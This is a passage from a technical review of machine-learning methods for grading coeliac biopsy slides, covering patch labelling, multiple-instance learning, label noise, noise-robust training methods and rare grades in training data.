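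Hong and colleagues also repeated the hospital experiment with fewer pathologists, leaving some out at random. GLAD's performance collapsed because it had too few labels to estimate reliability. RaLMPH remained stable, as did majority voting and soft labels, which don't estimate reliability. For a coeliac dataset with two or three Marsh grades per biopsy, soft labels are probably the safer choice.

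## From a slide's grade to the labels of its image patches

A Marsh grade describes a whole biopsy, but a classifier learns from small patches of its image, because a whole-slide image is too big to process at once and shrinking it would destroy the detail. If an image of a 2.5 cm square of glass were shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, each pixel would be about 0.11 mm wide. A villus 0.4 mm tall would be about four pixels high, and its lymphocytes would be too small to see. Jaeckle and colleagues worked at about one micrometre per pixel. At that resolution, the same square would give roughly 9,500 non-overlapping patches of 256 by 256 pixels, many of them blank glass.

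Pathologists grade whole slides and rarely grade the thousands of patches in each one, so a program trained on individual patches needs another source of labels.

### Copying the slide's grade to every patch

The simplest method gives every patch the grade of its slide. Suppose a slide from a coeliac patient yields 1,000 patches and 400 of them look normal, because the damage is uneven or because some patches show only the glands beneath the lining. All 1,000 get the label "coeliac", so 40% of the labels are wrong. Having more pathologists grade the slide would not remove these errors, because its grade is already correct.

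All the errors are normal-looking patches labelled "coeliac", since every patch from a healthy slide is correctly labelled. If the training set also includes 1,000 patches from a healthy slide, it has 1,400 normal-looking patches, of which 400 (29%) are labelled "coeliac". The average penalty on these patches is lowest when the classifier's output matches that share, so training pushes the output towards 0.29 instead of 0. For visibly damaged patches, which are all labelled "coeliac", it pushes the output towards 1.

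Averaging the outputs over a slide can still classify it correctly. A healthy slide averages 0.29. A slide with damage in 60% of its patches averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.71, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two. Averaging fails when the damage is sparse. A slide with damage in 10% of its patches averages 0.36 and would be classified as healthy at the same threshold.

### CeliacNet

Sali and colleagues used copied labels for CeliacNet, their 2019 classifier of Marsh grades. They collected 162 slides from 34 coeliac patients at the University of Virginia, whose median age was just under 11. Most slides held several pieces of tissue, which gave 336 images. Two medical professionals graded the images, and a pathologist specialising in gastroenterology validated the grades. The paper does not report how often the three agreed.

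The images covered Marsh I, IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, but not Marsh II or healthy biopsies. CeliacNet's task therefore did not include detecting coeliac disease or separating Marsh I from Marsh II. It would assign one of its four grades even to a healthy biopsy.

The researchers cut each image into overlapping patches of 500 by 500 pixels and gave each patch its image's grade. They used a clustering program to discard patches that were mostly background, and corrected the colours to match an image that a pathologist had chosen. They then trained a version of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on about 50,000 patches per grade.

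If the scanner recorded about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, as is usual at the magnification they used, each patch was about 0.125 mm wide. That is too small to contain a whole villus, so the classifier could not have compared the lengths of villi and crypts as a pathologist does, and had to rely on other features of the tissue. To identify those features, the researchers made heat maps of 350 images, highlighting the areas that most influenced the output. Most of the maps highlighted surface cells together with either lymphocytes or goblet cells, which produce mucus. Some highlighted Brunner's glands, which lie under the bulb and are not part of the Marsh score.

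The test set for CeliacNet had 120 images from 15 patients. Recall is the share of patches from a grade that the classifier put in that grade, and precision is the share of the patches it put in a grade that belonged there.

| Slide's grade | Images | Patches | Patch recall | Patch precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 6,988 | 90% | 93% |
| IIIa | 21 | 6,615 | 85% | 94% |
| IIIb | 44 | 7,695 | 89% | 84% |
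| IIIc | 35 | 7,369 | 91% | 86% |

About three-quarters of the misgraded patches ended up in IIIb or IIIc. The test patches also had labels copied from their slides, so some of these "errors" may be correct grades. But recall this high is a little suspicious. If many patches looked milder than their slide's grade, a classifier that graded the tissue perfectly would disagree with many of the copied labels. Either the damage was unusually uniform, or the classifier picked up something that all the patches of a slide shared, possibly the staining or traits of the individual patient. Sali and colleagues call the test set independent, but they do not state that its 15 patients were absent from the training set.

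The four grade probabilities were summed over all of an image's patches, 239 on average, and the image received the grade with the highest total. This graded all 120 images correctly, even though patch recall was 85% to 91%. An image is misgraded only if a wrong grade's total exceeds the right one's, and a minority of misgraded patches scattered over many images does not cause that. Summing would not help if the errors were concentrated in one image, as can happen when a slanted cut distorts most of its patches.

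### 120 slides from 15 patients

A perfect score on these 120 images is weaker evidence than a perfect score on images from 120 different patients, because each patient supplied eight on average, from the same intestine and the same laboratory. If the classifier grades one of a patient's images correctly, it will probably grade the others correctly too.

When every test succeeds, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the success rate p for which

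pⁿ = 0.025

where n is the number of independent tests. With n = 120, p is 97.0%. With n = 15, it is 78.2%. The images from one patient are not perfect copies of each other, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two, but the lower one is the safer guide to how CeliacNet would do on new patients. For individual grades there is even less evidence. If each patient's images all had the same grade, there would be fewer than four patients per grade on average, and four successes out of four give a lower limit of only 40%.

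The same problem affects the published confidence intervals for patches. Sali and colleagues give 88.8% to 90.3% for Marsh I. The usual formula produces this interval if it treats all 6,988 patches as independent, but neighbouring patches share half their pixels.

### Training on the most suspicious patches

Multiple-instance learning avoids copying a slide's label to every patch by applying the label to the whole group of patches, called a bag. A coeliac slide is a bag with some diseased patches, which nobody has to identify, and a healthy slide is a bag with none. In *Multiple-instance-learning-based detection of coeliac disease in histological whole-slide images*, Denholm, Schreiber and colleagues applied this idea to 1,163 normal and 680 coeliac slides, all clear-cut cases. On 34 slides from a new source, 17 of them coeliac, their classifier made two errors, both coeliac slides that it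 missed.

Jaeckle and colleagues, from the same group, trained their 2025 classifier on ordinary hospital cases, including other diseases. Each training step worked as follows:

1. Draw 100 patches at random from one slide.
2. Run the current version of the classifier on all of them.
3. If the slide's label is "coeliac", give that label to the 20 patches with the highest outputs and discard the other 80. If the label is "not coeliac", give it to all 100.
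4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the penalty on these patches.

In the earlier example, about 60 of the 100 patches drawn from the coeliac slide would show damage. Once the classifier can rank patches reasonably well, nearly all of the top 20 will be damaged, so very few will have wrong labels. But training will ignore about 40 other damaged patches.

Training has to start before the classifier can rank patches. Jaeckle and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Its first choice of 20 patches is presumably close to random, so about eight would look normal and have the wrong label. But healthy slides supply many similar patches labelled "not coeliac", which lower the network's output for normal-looking tissue. Far fewer patches with that label resemble damaged tissue, so the outputs for damaged patches rise and the next choice of 20 is better.

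To classify a new slide, the researchers ran the classifier on every patch and averaged the outputs. They chose the threshold that best separated coeliac from other slides in data held back from training, instead of fixing it at 0.5. This allows for coeliac slides that contain much normal tissue. Accuracy on slides from a new hospital was above 95%.

### Where the rule breaks

If only 10 of the 100 patches show damage, copying the slide's label to every patch would mislabel the other 90. Choosing 20 patches is better, but at least 10 of them will still be normal-looking patches labelled "coeliac".

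Choosing patches cannot help if the slide shows no disease. Hospital reports usually give a diagnosis for the patient, who may have several slides. Jaeckle and colleagues, in their 2026 study of children, compared biopsies from the bulb and from further down the duodenum in 113 patients at Edinburgh. The classifier's outputs for the two sites often differed widely. The area under the curve was 91.8% for the bulb alone, 87.1% for the lower site alone and 96.6% for the two outputs averaged. If a patient has damage only in the bulb, the slide from the lower site may look entirely healthy and still have the label "coeliac". The 2025 rule would then train the classifier to call 20 healthy patches diseased.

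The rule can also reinforce early mistakes, because the classifier's own outputs determine what it learns next. If most coeliac slides come from a hospital with unusually dark staining, the early classifier may give dark patches slightly higher outputs. The program then selects those patches and labels them "coeliac", which raises the outputs for dark patches further. The training data for the 2026 study were similarly uneven across hospitals, with one centre, Heartlands, supplying 633 of the 961 coeliac patients but only 563 of the 6,262 normal ones. Jaeckle and colleagues corrected the stain colours and adjusted how often training drew on each hospital. They also validated each classifier on a hospital that had supplied none of its training slides, which should expose this kind of shortcut.

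A subtler bias is that the classifier probably trains on few patches with mild disease. The patches with the highest outputs are likely those with the flattest tissue, so patches with slight damage seldom reach the top 20.

The rule is harder to apply to Marsh grades because it depends on every patch of a healthy slide being healthy, and no other grade is uniform in this way. A IIIb slide can contain normal areas and areas of IIIa, and a IIIc slide can contain areas that look like IIIb. If the researchers trained a detector for IIIb and labelled every patch from the other slides "not IIIb", they would mislabel the IIIb-like areas of the IIIc slides.

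One fix would be to replace the grades with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the damage reaches at least IIIa, at least IIIb, or IIIc. If the grade records the worst area, no patch of a IIIb slide should reach IIIc, and the rule works again for each question. That assumption is reasonable for atrophy, since pathologists typically report the most abnormal site. It suits Marsh I less well, because that grade depends on the number of lymphocytes per 100 surface cells, which may be estimated poorly from a single patch.

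### Weighting patches instead of choosing them

Newer versions of multiple-instance learning use no patch labels. Jaeckle and colleagues (2026) used a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tissue images, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. They then trained three types of classifier, CLAM, ABMIL and TransMIL, to combine the lists into one output per slide.

These designs use attention, which means that the classifier learns how much weight to give each patch. In its basic form, a small network gives patch k a score sₖ, and the patch's weight is

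aₖ = exp(sₖ) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all patches)

The weights add up to 1, and the slide's summary is the weighted average of its patches' lists. If a slide has 100 damaged patches that score 4 and 900 normal ones that score 0, the damaged patches make up 10% of the slide but get 86% of the weight in its summary. Training applies the penalty only to the slide's output, so no normal-looking patch gets the label "coeliac".

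Attention weights can still reflect stain colour or some other shortcut. TransMIL also compares patches with one another, which might let a classifier relate a villus in one patch to a crypt in the next. In the 2026 study, all three designs performed well, and averaging them improved results only slightly.

Researchers working on other organs have adapted attention mechanisms to grades. *Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization* (2026) covers precancerous changes in the gullet, graded as none, low-grade or high-grade. Its classifier scores every patch separately for each class, so a patch can count as evidence for low-grade change without counting towards high-grade.

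*REMIL-IBD* (Banerjee, Aasprong and colleagues, 2026) grades bowel inflammation from slide labels. According to *Multimodal Fusion Methods for Whole-Slide Images and Clinical Data* (2026), the method first uses a separate tissue-mapping program to keep only patches with relevant tissue, and its training penalty takes the order of the grades into account. Because the program selects patches before the grading classifier has learned anything, the classifier's early mistakes cannot distort the selection. A coeliac version could keep only patches that contain villus surface.

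Results vary with the feature being graded. A classifier in *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology* (2025) graded stomach biopsies with an accuracy of 94.7% for chronic gastritis, 88.3% for acute inflammation and 76.4% for intestinal metaplasia, in which the stomach lining comes to resemble that of the intestine. Some of the difference may come from how common each grade was. For prostate grading, Arrivat, Peyret and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging whole slide difficulty in Multiple Instance Learning*, added a measure of each slide's difficulty to the training, based on disagreement between an expert and a non-expert. This improved the results, most for the higher Gleason grades.

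### Marsh grades from slide labels

Coeliac research has no clear equivalent from 2025 or 2026. For *Artificial Intelligence-driven Phenomics in Celiac Disease*, Rahmoune, Boutrid and Benchoufi (2026) searched the literature up to December 2025, and their table of key studies includes no model from 2025 that learned Marsh grades from slide labels. The table is selective and leaves out CeliacNet, so it may also be missing a small study of this kind.

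Recent work on severity has mostly turned to measurement. *MeasureNet* (Tyagi, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) used 750 low-magnification photographs of duodenal tissue, on which annotators had traced 2,617 villi and 4,211 crypts. The program learned to mark the start, middle and end of each villus and crypt, and calculated the ratio of villus length to crypt length. Where a crypt was only partly visible, it used a second program that outlined the base of the villi and the lower edge of the crypts. Its accuracy was 82.7% for detecting coeliac disease and 81% for grading it. The test set had only 70 images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

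Jaeckle, Bryant and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning-based detection of coeliac disease*, similarly trained programs to outline villi, crypts, surface cells and lymphocytes, then made the diagnosis from estimated ratios. Pathologists can spot a wrong outline more easily than a wrong grade on a patch. But outline labels take much longer to make, and turning a ratio into a Marsh grade still requires a cut-off.

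PathAI has tried measurement on badly cut tissue. In *AI-powered pathology yields quantitative and reproducible features capturing disease severity*, Tauber, Glickman and colleagues (2026) ran the company's CeliacExplore program on 135 biopsies from a drug trial. The program's density of intraepithelial lymphocytes correlated at 0.68 with the Marsh score, compared with 0.44 (ignoring the sign) for its measure of villus and crypt area. A formula combining three of the program's features predicted the villus-to-crypt ratio with a typical error of 0.58 on well-oriented slides and 0.56 on badly oriented ones, which suggests that orientation affects the program less than it affects a human reader. Both errors are about two and a half times the typical difference of 0.23 between the two trained readers in the Taavela study, and are too large to place a biopsy reliably on one side of a cut-off of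 2.

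## How wrong labels damage a classifier, and methods that limit the damage

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels that correct use of the scale would give. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 papers, with estimates of disagreement between scorers, or between one scorer's repeated readings, ranging from 5% to 40%. Marsh grades belong near the top of that range. The two readings in the Swedish children's study differed for 36% of biopsies, so at least 18% of the readings were wrong. The harm to a classifier depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

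### Four patterns of error

Random label noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong grades. If 20% of the labels for slides of one true grade on a six-step Marsh scale (0, I, II, IIIa, IIIb, IIIc) are wrong at random, each of the five wrong grades gets 4% of those labels. Typing mistakes and swapped slides come closest to this pattern.

With grade-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the correct grade. In the Columbia study, for example, the outside pathologists often called mild damage normal but never called IIIb or IIIc damage normal.

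With image-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies among biopsies with the same correct grade. For example, every scorer may misgrade a slanted section of damaged lining but correctly grade a well-cut section from the same block. Xue, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Medical Image Classification from Noisy Labeled Data*, consider this the usual kind of label noise in medical images.

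Scorer-dependent noise comes from personal habits, such as the strictness that PathAI's correction terms estimate. One training set can contain all four.

### How errors move the boundary between grades

A transition matrix, which the Dawid-Skene method estimates for each scorer, can also describe the errors of a whole group of scorers. If T(i, j) is its entry for true grade i and recorded grade j, then for any set of similar biopsies,

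Share recorded as j = sum over all grades i of (share truly i × T(i, j))

Take a group in which 60% are truly IIIa and 40% truly IIIb. Suppose scorers record 30% of IIIa biopsies as IIIb and never make the opposite mistake. The labels in the group are then:

- IIIa: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- IIIb: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58

As with copied patch labels, the classifier learns how often similar biopsies receive each label. Here 58% are labeled IIIb, so it grades them IIIb, although IIIa is more likely. It will choose IIIa only where more than 71% of similar biopsies are truly IIIa (0.5 ÷ 0.7). More training data would not help, because the new labels would contain the same error. The effect would be similar if hospitals recorded 27% of IIIa biopsies as normal, as in the Columbia study, and labeled all normal biopsies correctly. A classifier would then report IIIa only when its true probability was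 above 69%.

Now suppose scorers make both mistakes equally often, 30% of the time. The share recorded as IIIa is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the classifier still predicts IIIa. With two grades, equal error rates below 50% never change which grade is recorded more often. With K grades and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the most likely true grade is still recorded most often until the error rate reaches (K − 1) ÷ K, which is 83% for six grades.

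Random errors still make the classifier's probabilities less certain than they should be, at 0.54 instead of 0.6. They also shrink the lead of the correct grade from 20 percentage points to 8, so detecting that lead with the same confidence takes about six times as many biopsies.

Image-dependent noise can mislead a classifier even when errors are few. Suppose 5% of slides are slanted sections of atrophic lining, and scorers call 80% of these normal. Only 4% of labels are wrong, but the classifier learns that slanted atrophy is normal. A single transition matrix does not show this problem because it averages the error rates for these slides with those for well-cut ones.

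### Memorising wrong labels

Early in training, the classifier learns features that many images of a grade have in common. A wrong label conflicts with those features, so the classifier can fit that label only by learning something peculiar to the image, perhaps a fold in the tissue. A large network has enough parameters to do this eventually. *Hard Sample Aware Noise Robust Learning for Histopathology Image Classification* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which networks learned easy, correctly labelled images first and hard or mislabelled ones later.

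Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, measured the effect of wrong labels on 107,180 patches from colorectal cancer slides, which show nine types of tissue. They changed some of the training labels, left the test labels alone and trained a standard network, ResNet-50. With 50% random errors, its accuracy at its best epoch was 93.8%, close to the 94.4% it reached with 20% errors, but it averaged only 52.3% over the last five epochs. Random errors had barely affected what the network could learn, as expected from the arithmetic, and nearly all the damage came from the network memorising wrong labels.

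Ma and colleagues also created label errors that depended on the image. A network trained on correct labels estimated how much each patch resembled each of the other eight tissue types, and a program chose each wrong label at random, with probabilities proportional to those estimates. With 50% of the labels wrong in this way, accuracy peaked at 76.6% and ended at 56.5%. For some patches, half of the similar-looking patches now had the same wrong label, so the network learned the mistake before it memorised any labels.

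Developers can avoid much of the memorisation by keeping the version of the classifier that does best on a held-back validation set. That set will contain wrong labels too, but it still worked well for choosing a version in these experiments. The chosen version scored 93.0% with random errors and 76.3% with image-dependent errors, both close to the peak.

### The PANDA challenge

Entrants in the PANDA challenge, a 2020 competition in grading prostate biopsies, had to deal with wrong labels on a large scale. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes how 1,290 developers trained programs on 10,616 biopsies. A Dutch hospital supplied 5,160 of these, with labels taken from its routine pathology reports. The other 5,456 came from Sweden, where one prostate specialist graded them all. The organisers took more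 care over most of the test labels, using panels of three specialists for the Dutch biopsies, four for the Swedish and six for an American set.

Several leading teams suspected errors in the training labels, so they used software to find biopsies whose recorded grade was far from the classifier's prediction, then removed or relabelled them. They repeated this as the classifier improved, changing more labels each time. Fifteen programs went forward to independent tests. Their average quadratically weighted kappa with the specialists was 0.931 on biopsies from the two original centres, 0.862 on the American set and 0.868 on another Swedish set.

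These scores do not isolate the effect of the cleaning, because all fifteen teams also averaged the predictions of several models. Bulten and colleagues suggest that having several pathologists grade each training biopsy might have improved the programs further, but there were too many to regrade.

The programs' most common error on the two outside sets was to call benign tissue low-grade cancer. A representative program's specificity fell from 92.9% on the original centres' biopsies to 75.2% on the American ones. Bulten and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the images, because European and American specialists agreed closely when they graded each other's biopsies.

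### Correcting for known errors

If developers know the transition matrix, they can account for the scorers' errors during training. The classifier estimates the probabilities of the true grades, and the program multiplies them by the matrix to predict the recorded labels. The penalty depends on how well that prediction matches the recorded labels. In the earlier example, an output of 0.6 for IIIa becomes 0.42, which matches the labels, so training settles on 0.6. The finished classifier skips the multiplication and outputs its estimates for the true grades.

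The matrix has to be accurate. If the true probability of IIIa is 0.6 and scorers record only 10% of IIIa biopsies as IIIb, the share labelled IIIa is 0.54. A program set to a rate of 30% will estimate the probability as 0.54 ÷ 0.7 = 0.77, and the classifier will choose IIIa whenever its true probability is above 39%. An expert could measure the rate by regrading a sample, but even with 100 true IIIa biopsies, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and few hospitals could find 100 examples of Marsh II.

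Other methods estimate the matrix from the noisy labels. Ma and colleagues tested two of these, T-Revision and VolMinNet. With 20% random errors, their best epochs reached 96.1% and 96.2%, against 94.4% for plain training. With 50% image-dependent errors, the versions selected on the validation set scored 63.4% and 72.2%, both below plain training's 76.3%. Both methods assume that one matrix fits every image, which is not true when the errors depend on the image.

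### Selecting the labels to trust

Networks learn wrong labels late, so an image that still incurs a high penalty after a few epochs is more likely to be mislabeled. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, applies this by training two networks side by side. In every small batch, each network picks the images with the lowest penalties for the other to train on. The two start from different random settings and make different errors, so neither simply reinforces its own errors. The developer must set the share of images to discard, which requires knowing the error rate.

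DivideMix, a 2020 method, does not need that figure. It fits two bell curves to the penalties, one for trusted images and one for suspect images. It keeps the suspect images in training but replaces their labels with the networks' own predictions.

On the colorectal patches with 50% image-dependent errors, co-teaching reached 89.6% and DivideMix 88.4% when the validation set was used to select the version of each model. Both scores were about 12 points above plain training. Both methods also memorised much less. Over the last five epochs, co-teaching still averaged 86.5%, against 56.5% for plain training.

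### Relabelling

Zhu and colleagues try to distinguish hard images from mislabelled ones. They train a classifier, record the probability it gives to each image's label at every epoch, and call images with a high average probability "easy". They then deliberately mislabel some of the easy images, retrain, and use the new probability histories to train a second, small classifier to tell wrong labels from hard images. They apply this classifier to the remaining images, train a correction model on the easy and hard ones, and replace doubtful labels with its predictions. After several rounds, they drop the images they still cannot resolve. They report better results than earlier methods on data with artificial label errors and on slides from a Beijing hospital.

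Relabelling helps only where the classifier is more reliable than the label. If 10% of labels are wrong and the classifier classifies 85% of slides correctly, replacing every label with its prediction would raise the label error rate to 15%. Xue and colleagues argue that medical datasets usually have fewer wrong labels than web image datasets, so machine-made labels can add errors, especially on hard cases.

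### Label smoothing

Label smoothing reduces the benefit a classifier gets from memorising wrong labels. Suppose a developer replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1. With an ordinary label, a classifier that moves from an even guess to near certainty in that label cuts its penalty from 0.69 to almost nothing. With a smoothed label, the penalty cannot fall below 0.33, so memorising a wrong label reduces the penalty by about half as much.

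Smoothing does not correct one-sided errors. In the earlier example, it would change the recorded shares from 0.42 and 0.58 to 0.44 and 0.56, and the classifier would still choose IIIb. It also smooths clear-cut and doubtful slides equally. Zhang, Gu and colleagues instead take the uncertainty from phrases such as "maybe" and "not excluded" in doctors' notes, and report a significant improvement over existing methods (*Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, 2025). Pathology reports contain similar phrases, so a coeliac dataset could use the same idea.

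Ma and colleagues used smoothing as one of several fixes to DISC, a method that sorts images into trusted, difficult and relabelled groups. They smoothed labels in the early epochs, added a penalty term with an upper limit so that implausible labels had less influence, and set separate thresholds for common and rare classes. On retinal photographs, the revised version reached 58.2%, up from 44.3%. They did not report how much each change contributed.

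### Pretrained embeddings

A developer can also train only a small classifier on the labels and leave the rest of the system unchanged. A foundation model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the classifier takes as input. Because the foundation model is not trained on the labels, wrong labels cannot distort the embeddings.

Dedieu, Nerrienet and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive-Based Deep Embeddings for Label Noise-Resilient Histopathology Image Classification*, tested this on six public datasets with eight pretrained models. The table shows accuracy on BACH, a set of breast tissue images in four classes (normal, benign, in situ cancer and invasive cancer), after training on 320 images.

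| Method | No added errors | 40% random errors | 40% class-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on images | 78.2% | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| DivideMix | 79.6% | 64.9% | 61.3% |
| Phikon embeddings | 77.4% | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| CTransPath embeddings | 83.7% | 77.2% | 66.9% |

With 40% random label errors, CTransPath lost only 6.5 points, while plain training lost 37. Phikon did much worse than CTransPath, although both were trained on tissue images. Dedieu and colleagues attribute the difference to CTransPath's contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of an image and different embeddings to different images. The other contrastive models also held up better than the non-contrastive ones, but researchers do not fully understand why.

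Embeddings can lower accuracy somewhat when the labels are good. On MHIST, a set of colon polyp images in two classes, plain training reached 82.9% accuracy with the original labels, and CTransPath embeddings reached 80.4%. With 40% random label errors, plain training fell to 60.2% and CTransPath embeddings to 75.1%.

The BACH test set was probably easier than routine work. A pathologist labelled 100 test images, and the researchers left out 17 that the pathologist found uncertain. The rule for class-dependent errors in BACH is also strange, since it relabels normal images only as invasive cancer, a mistake that pathologists rarely make. CTransPath's result with these errors varied widely between runs (standard deviation 14.7 points).

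Training a small classifier on embeddings protects against memorisation but does not correct the labels. If scorers record 30% of IIIa biopsies as IIIb, the small classifier will learn the same 0.58 as a large network.

### Finding the mislabelled images

Instead of training around the errors, developers can try to find them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, track how uncertain a classifier is about each image during training. They measure uncertainty as entropy:

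Entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all grades)

Entropy is 0 when the classifier assigns all the probability to one grade and 1.39 when it assigns equal probability to four. It falls steadily during training for most correctly labelled images and stays high for mislabelled ones. But it can also stay high for difficult images with correct labels, so Li and colleagues count it as positive when the most probable grade matches the label and negative when it doesn't. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.17, which counts as +1.17 if the label is the first grade and −1.17 if it is any other.

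The program adds up these values over the 150 epochs. A difficult image typically starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, so its total ends up near the middle. A mislabelled image usually stays negative throughout. To set the cut-off, the researchers give a random share of the images a made-up grade, average the totals of those images, and flag every image whose total is below that average.

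They tested the method on patches from the Dutch PANDA slides, using the dataset's own outlines of benign tissue and Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 as correct labels. A program changed between 10% and 50% of the labels, and the method tried to find the changed ones. With 10% errors it had an F1 score of 73.2, compared with 61.3 for the best of ten other methods. Two methods that rely on pretrained embeddings, SIMIFEAT and LEMoN, scored 60.0 and 56.4. If false alarms and misses are equally common, a method with a score of 73 would flag 100 images in a set of 1,000 with 100 wrong labels, and 73 of the flagged images would be mislabelled. Deleting all 100 would cut the error rate from 10% to 3% and lose 27 correctly labelled images.

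Li and colleagues left out mixed patches, using only those in which one tissue type filled more than 80% of the tissue area, so the patches were easier to classify than whole slides. The artificial errors may also have been close to random. The program that generated them was meant to favour mistakes that a classifier makes often, but its formula shrinks the differences in frequency. If a classifier confuses a grade with three others 20%, 5% and 0% of the time, and the formula uses these proportions, the three wrong labels get shares of 37%, 32% and 31%.

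The method also did best on real errors, though by a smaller margin. On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared labels extracted from radiology reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. The method's F1 score was 83.6, against 80.3 for the next best method.

No method of this kind can find a mistake that most scorers share. If hospitals record 60% of slides with a certain type of mild atrophy as normal, the classifier learns to classify that type as normal. The wrong labels then match its predictions and appear correct, while the 40% that are correct look like errors. Deleting the flagged slides would remove the only accurate labels for that type. Li and colleagues also exclude disagreement between annotators from their method's scope and assume that each image has one right label.

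Sending the flagged slides to a pathologist is safer. Rereading 100 flagged slides at half an hour each takes 50 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. The pathologist should not see the recorded grade or the classifier's, and should also reread some unflagged slides to look for errors that the classifier shares with the recorded grades.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Most of the gains above come from experiments in which a computer changed the labels. Even the image-dependent errors in Ma and colleagues' experiments were easier to handle than real ones in one respect. The program drew each patch's chance of an error at random, so it mislabelled difficult patches no more often than easy ones.

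The same researchers also tested the methods on labels with real errors. One dataset had 1,600 training photographs of the retina, which community health workers had graded on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease. Specialists had set the test grades by consensus. This resembles training on routine Marsh grades and testing against an expert panel. Another dataset consisted of chest X-rays with training labels that a program had extracted from reports. For each method, the table gives the accuracy of the version selected using a noisy validation set.

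| Method | Colorectal patches, 50% artificial errors | Retina, real errors | Chest X-rays, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.3% | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| T-Revision | 63.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% |
| VolMinNet | 72.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% |
| Co-teaching | 89.6% | 36.9% | 35.8% |
| DivideMix | 88.4% | 52.7% | 33.6% |
| SCE (penalty with a limited term) | 90.4% | 55.1% | 38.2% |
| Repaired DISC | Not tested | 58.2% | 41.2% |

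Plain training with a validation set did better on the retina photographs than every remedy, including the researchers' own. Co-teaching, which had gained 13 points on the artificial errors, lost 22 points on these photographs. The remedies did better on the chest X-rays, but most of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues also tested the ten existing methods on a larger collection of retina photographs, and none beat plain training by even half a point.

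Selection methods fail on such data largely because they discard correctly labelled images of rare grades as errors. A classifier trains on few examples of a rare grade, so its penalties on them stay high even when their labels are correct. On the retina photographs, co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades. In a separate experiment on skin lesions with 20% artificial label errors, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare types early in training and never recognised either type. In a coeliac dataset, these methods would probably discard Marsh II first.

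### Difficult slides with correct labels

Discarding difficult slides can harm a classifier even when those slides have common grades. Pathologists most need help with borderline cases, and a classifier trained only on clear cases learns little about where the boundary between grades lies.

Arrivat and colleagues did the opposite with their 2,914 prostate slides, giving more weight in training to slides on which two pathologists disagreed. A prostate specialist, who had the patients' clinical details and extra stains, supplied the labels. A senior pathologist from outside the specialty then graded the same slides without that information. They disagreed about the worst Gleason grade on 18.3% of slides, and about only the other grade on a further 14%. During training, the researchers multiplied the penalty on disputed slides by between 1.3 and 10.

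In one classifier design, giving a weight of 4 to slides with a disputed worst grade and 3 to those with milder disagreements raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each grade) from 71.5% to 75.6%. Giving more weight to the undisputed slides instead lowered it to 71.2%. Across five designs, the better of the two methods raised accuracy on Gleason 5 by an average of 7.9 percentage points, which is probably three slides or fewer, judging by the published percentages. The gains were uneven, and with a different foundation model the extra weight made some designs slightly worse.

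The disputed slides in this study had labels from the better-informed reader, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the case for cleaning. In a set of old hospital reports, disputed slides are more likely to have wrong labels, and giving them extra weight would make the classifier learn the mistakes faster. A developer with only hospital labels could have an expert regrade the disputed slides before giving them extra weight.

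## Rare and missing grades in the training data

Methods that discard doubtful labels also tend to discard rare grades, so developers need to know which grades are rare in their data and why.

### Why some grades are scarce

Patients usually pass through Marsh II quickly, so few biopsies show it. Marsh IV is scarce because it accompanies rare complications. *Toward Precision Medicine in Celiac Disease* links this grade to refractory disease, which persists despite a gluten-free diet, and to an intestinal lymphoma.

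Researchers also affect how common each diagnosis is in a dataset when they choose which slides to collect. For Jaeckle and colleagues' 2025 classifier, Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge supplied 1,108 slides, 6.6% of them coeliac, and Heartlands Hospital supplied 1,317, 45% of them coeliac. Patients at the two hospitals are unlikely to differ that much, so someone probably sought out coeliac slides at Heartlands.

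Drug trials distort the mix of grades further, because each trial enrols patients at particular stages of disease. A trial of a drug for advanced liver scarring does not recruit people with healthy livers, so its archive will contain few of their biopsies.

### The grades behind AIM-MASH

PathAI trained its liver-scoring system, AIM-MASH, on archives of this kind. The European Medicines Agency lists six MASH trials in the training data. One trial enrolled only patients with stage 3 scarring, and another only patients with stage 4 (cirrhosis). These two trials supplied 75% of the images of slides stained to show scarring.

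The table gives the resulting counts for the segmentation programs, which mark features such as scar tissue on the image, and for the scoring program, which turns those marks into a stage.

| Scarring stage | Segmentation, training | Scoring, training | Scoring, first test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222 (3.6%) | 59 (4.6%) | 15 (2.4%) |
| 1 | 279 (4.5%) | 172 (13.3%) | 159 (25.1%) |
| 2 | 481 (7.7%) | 186 (14.4%) | 146 (23.1%) |
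| 3 | 1,453 (23.4%) | 483 (37.4%) | 278 (43.9%) |
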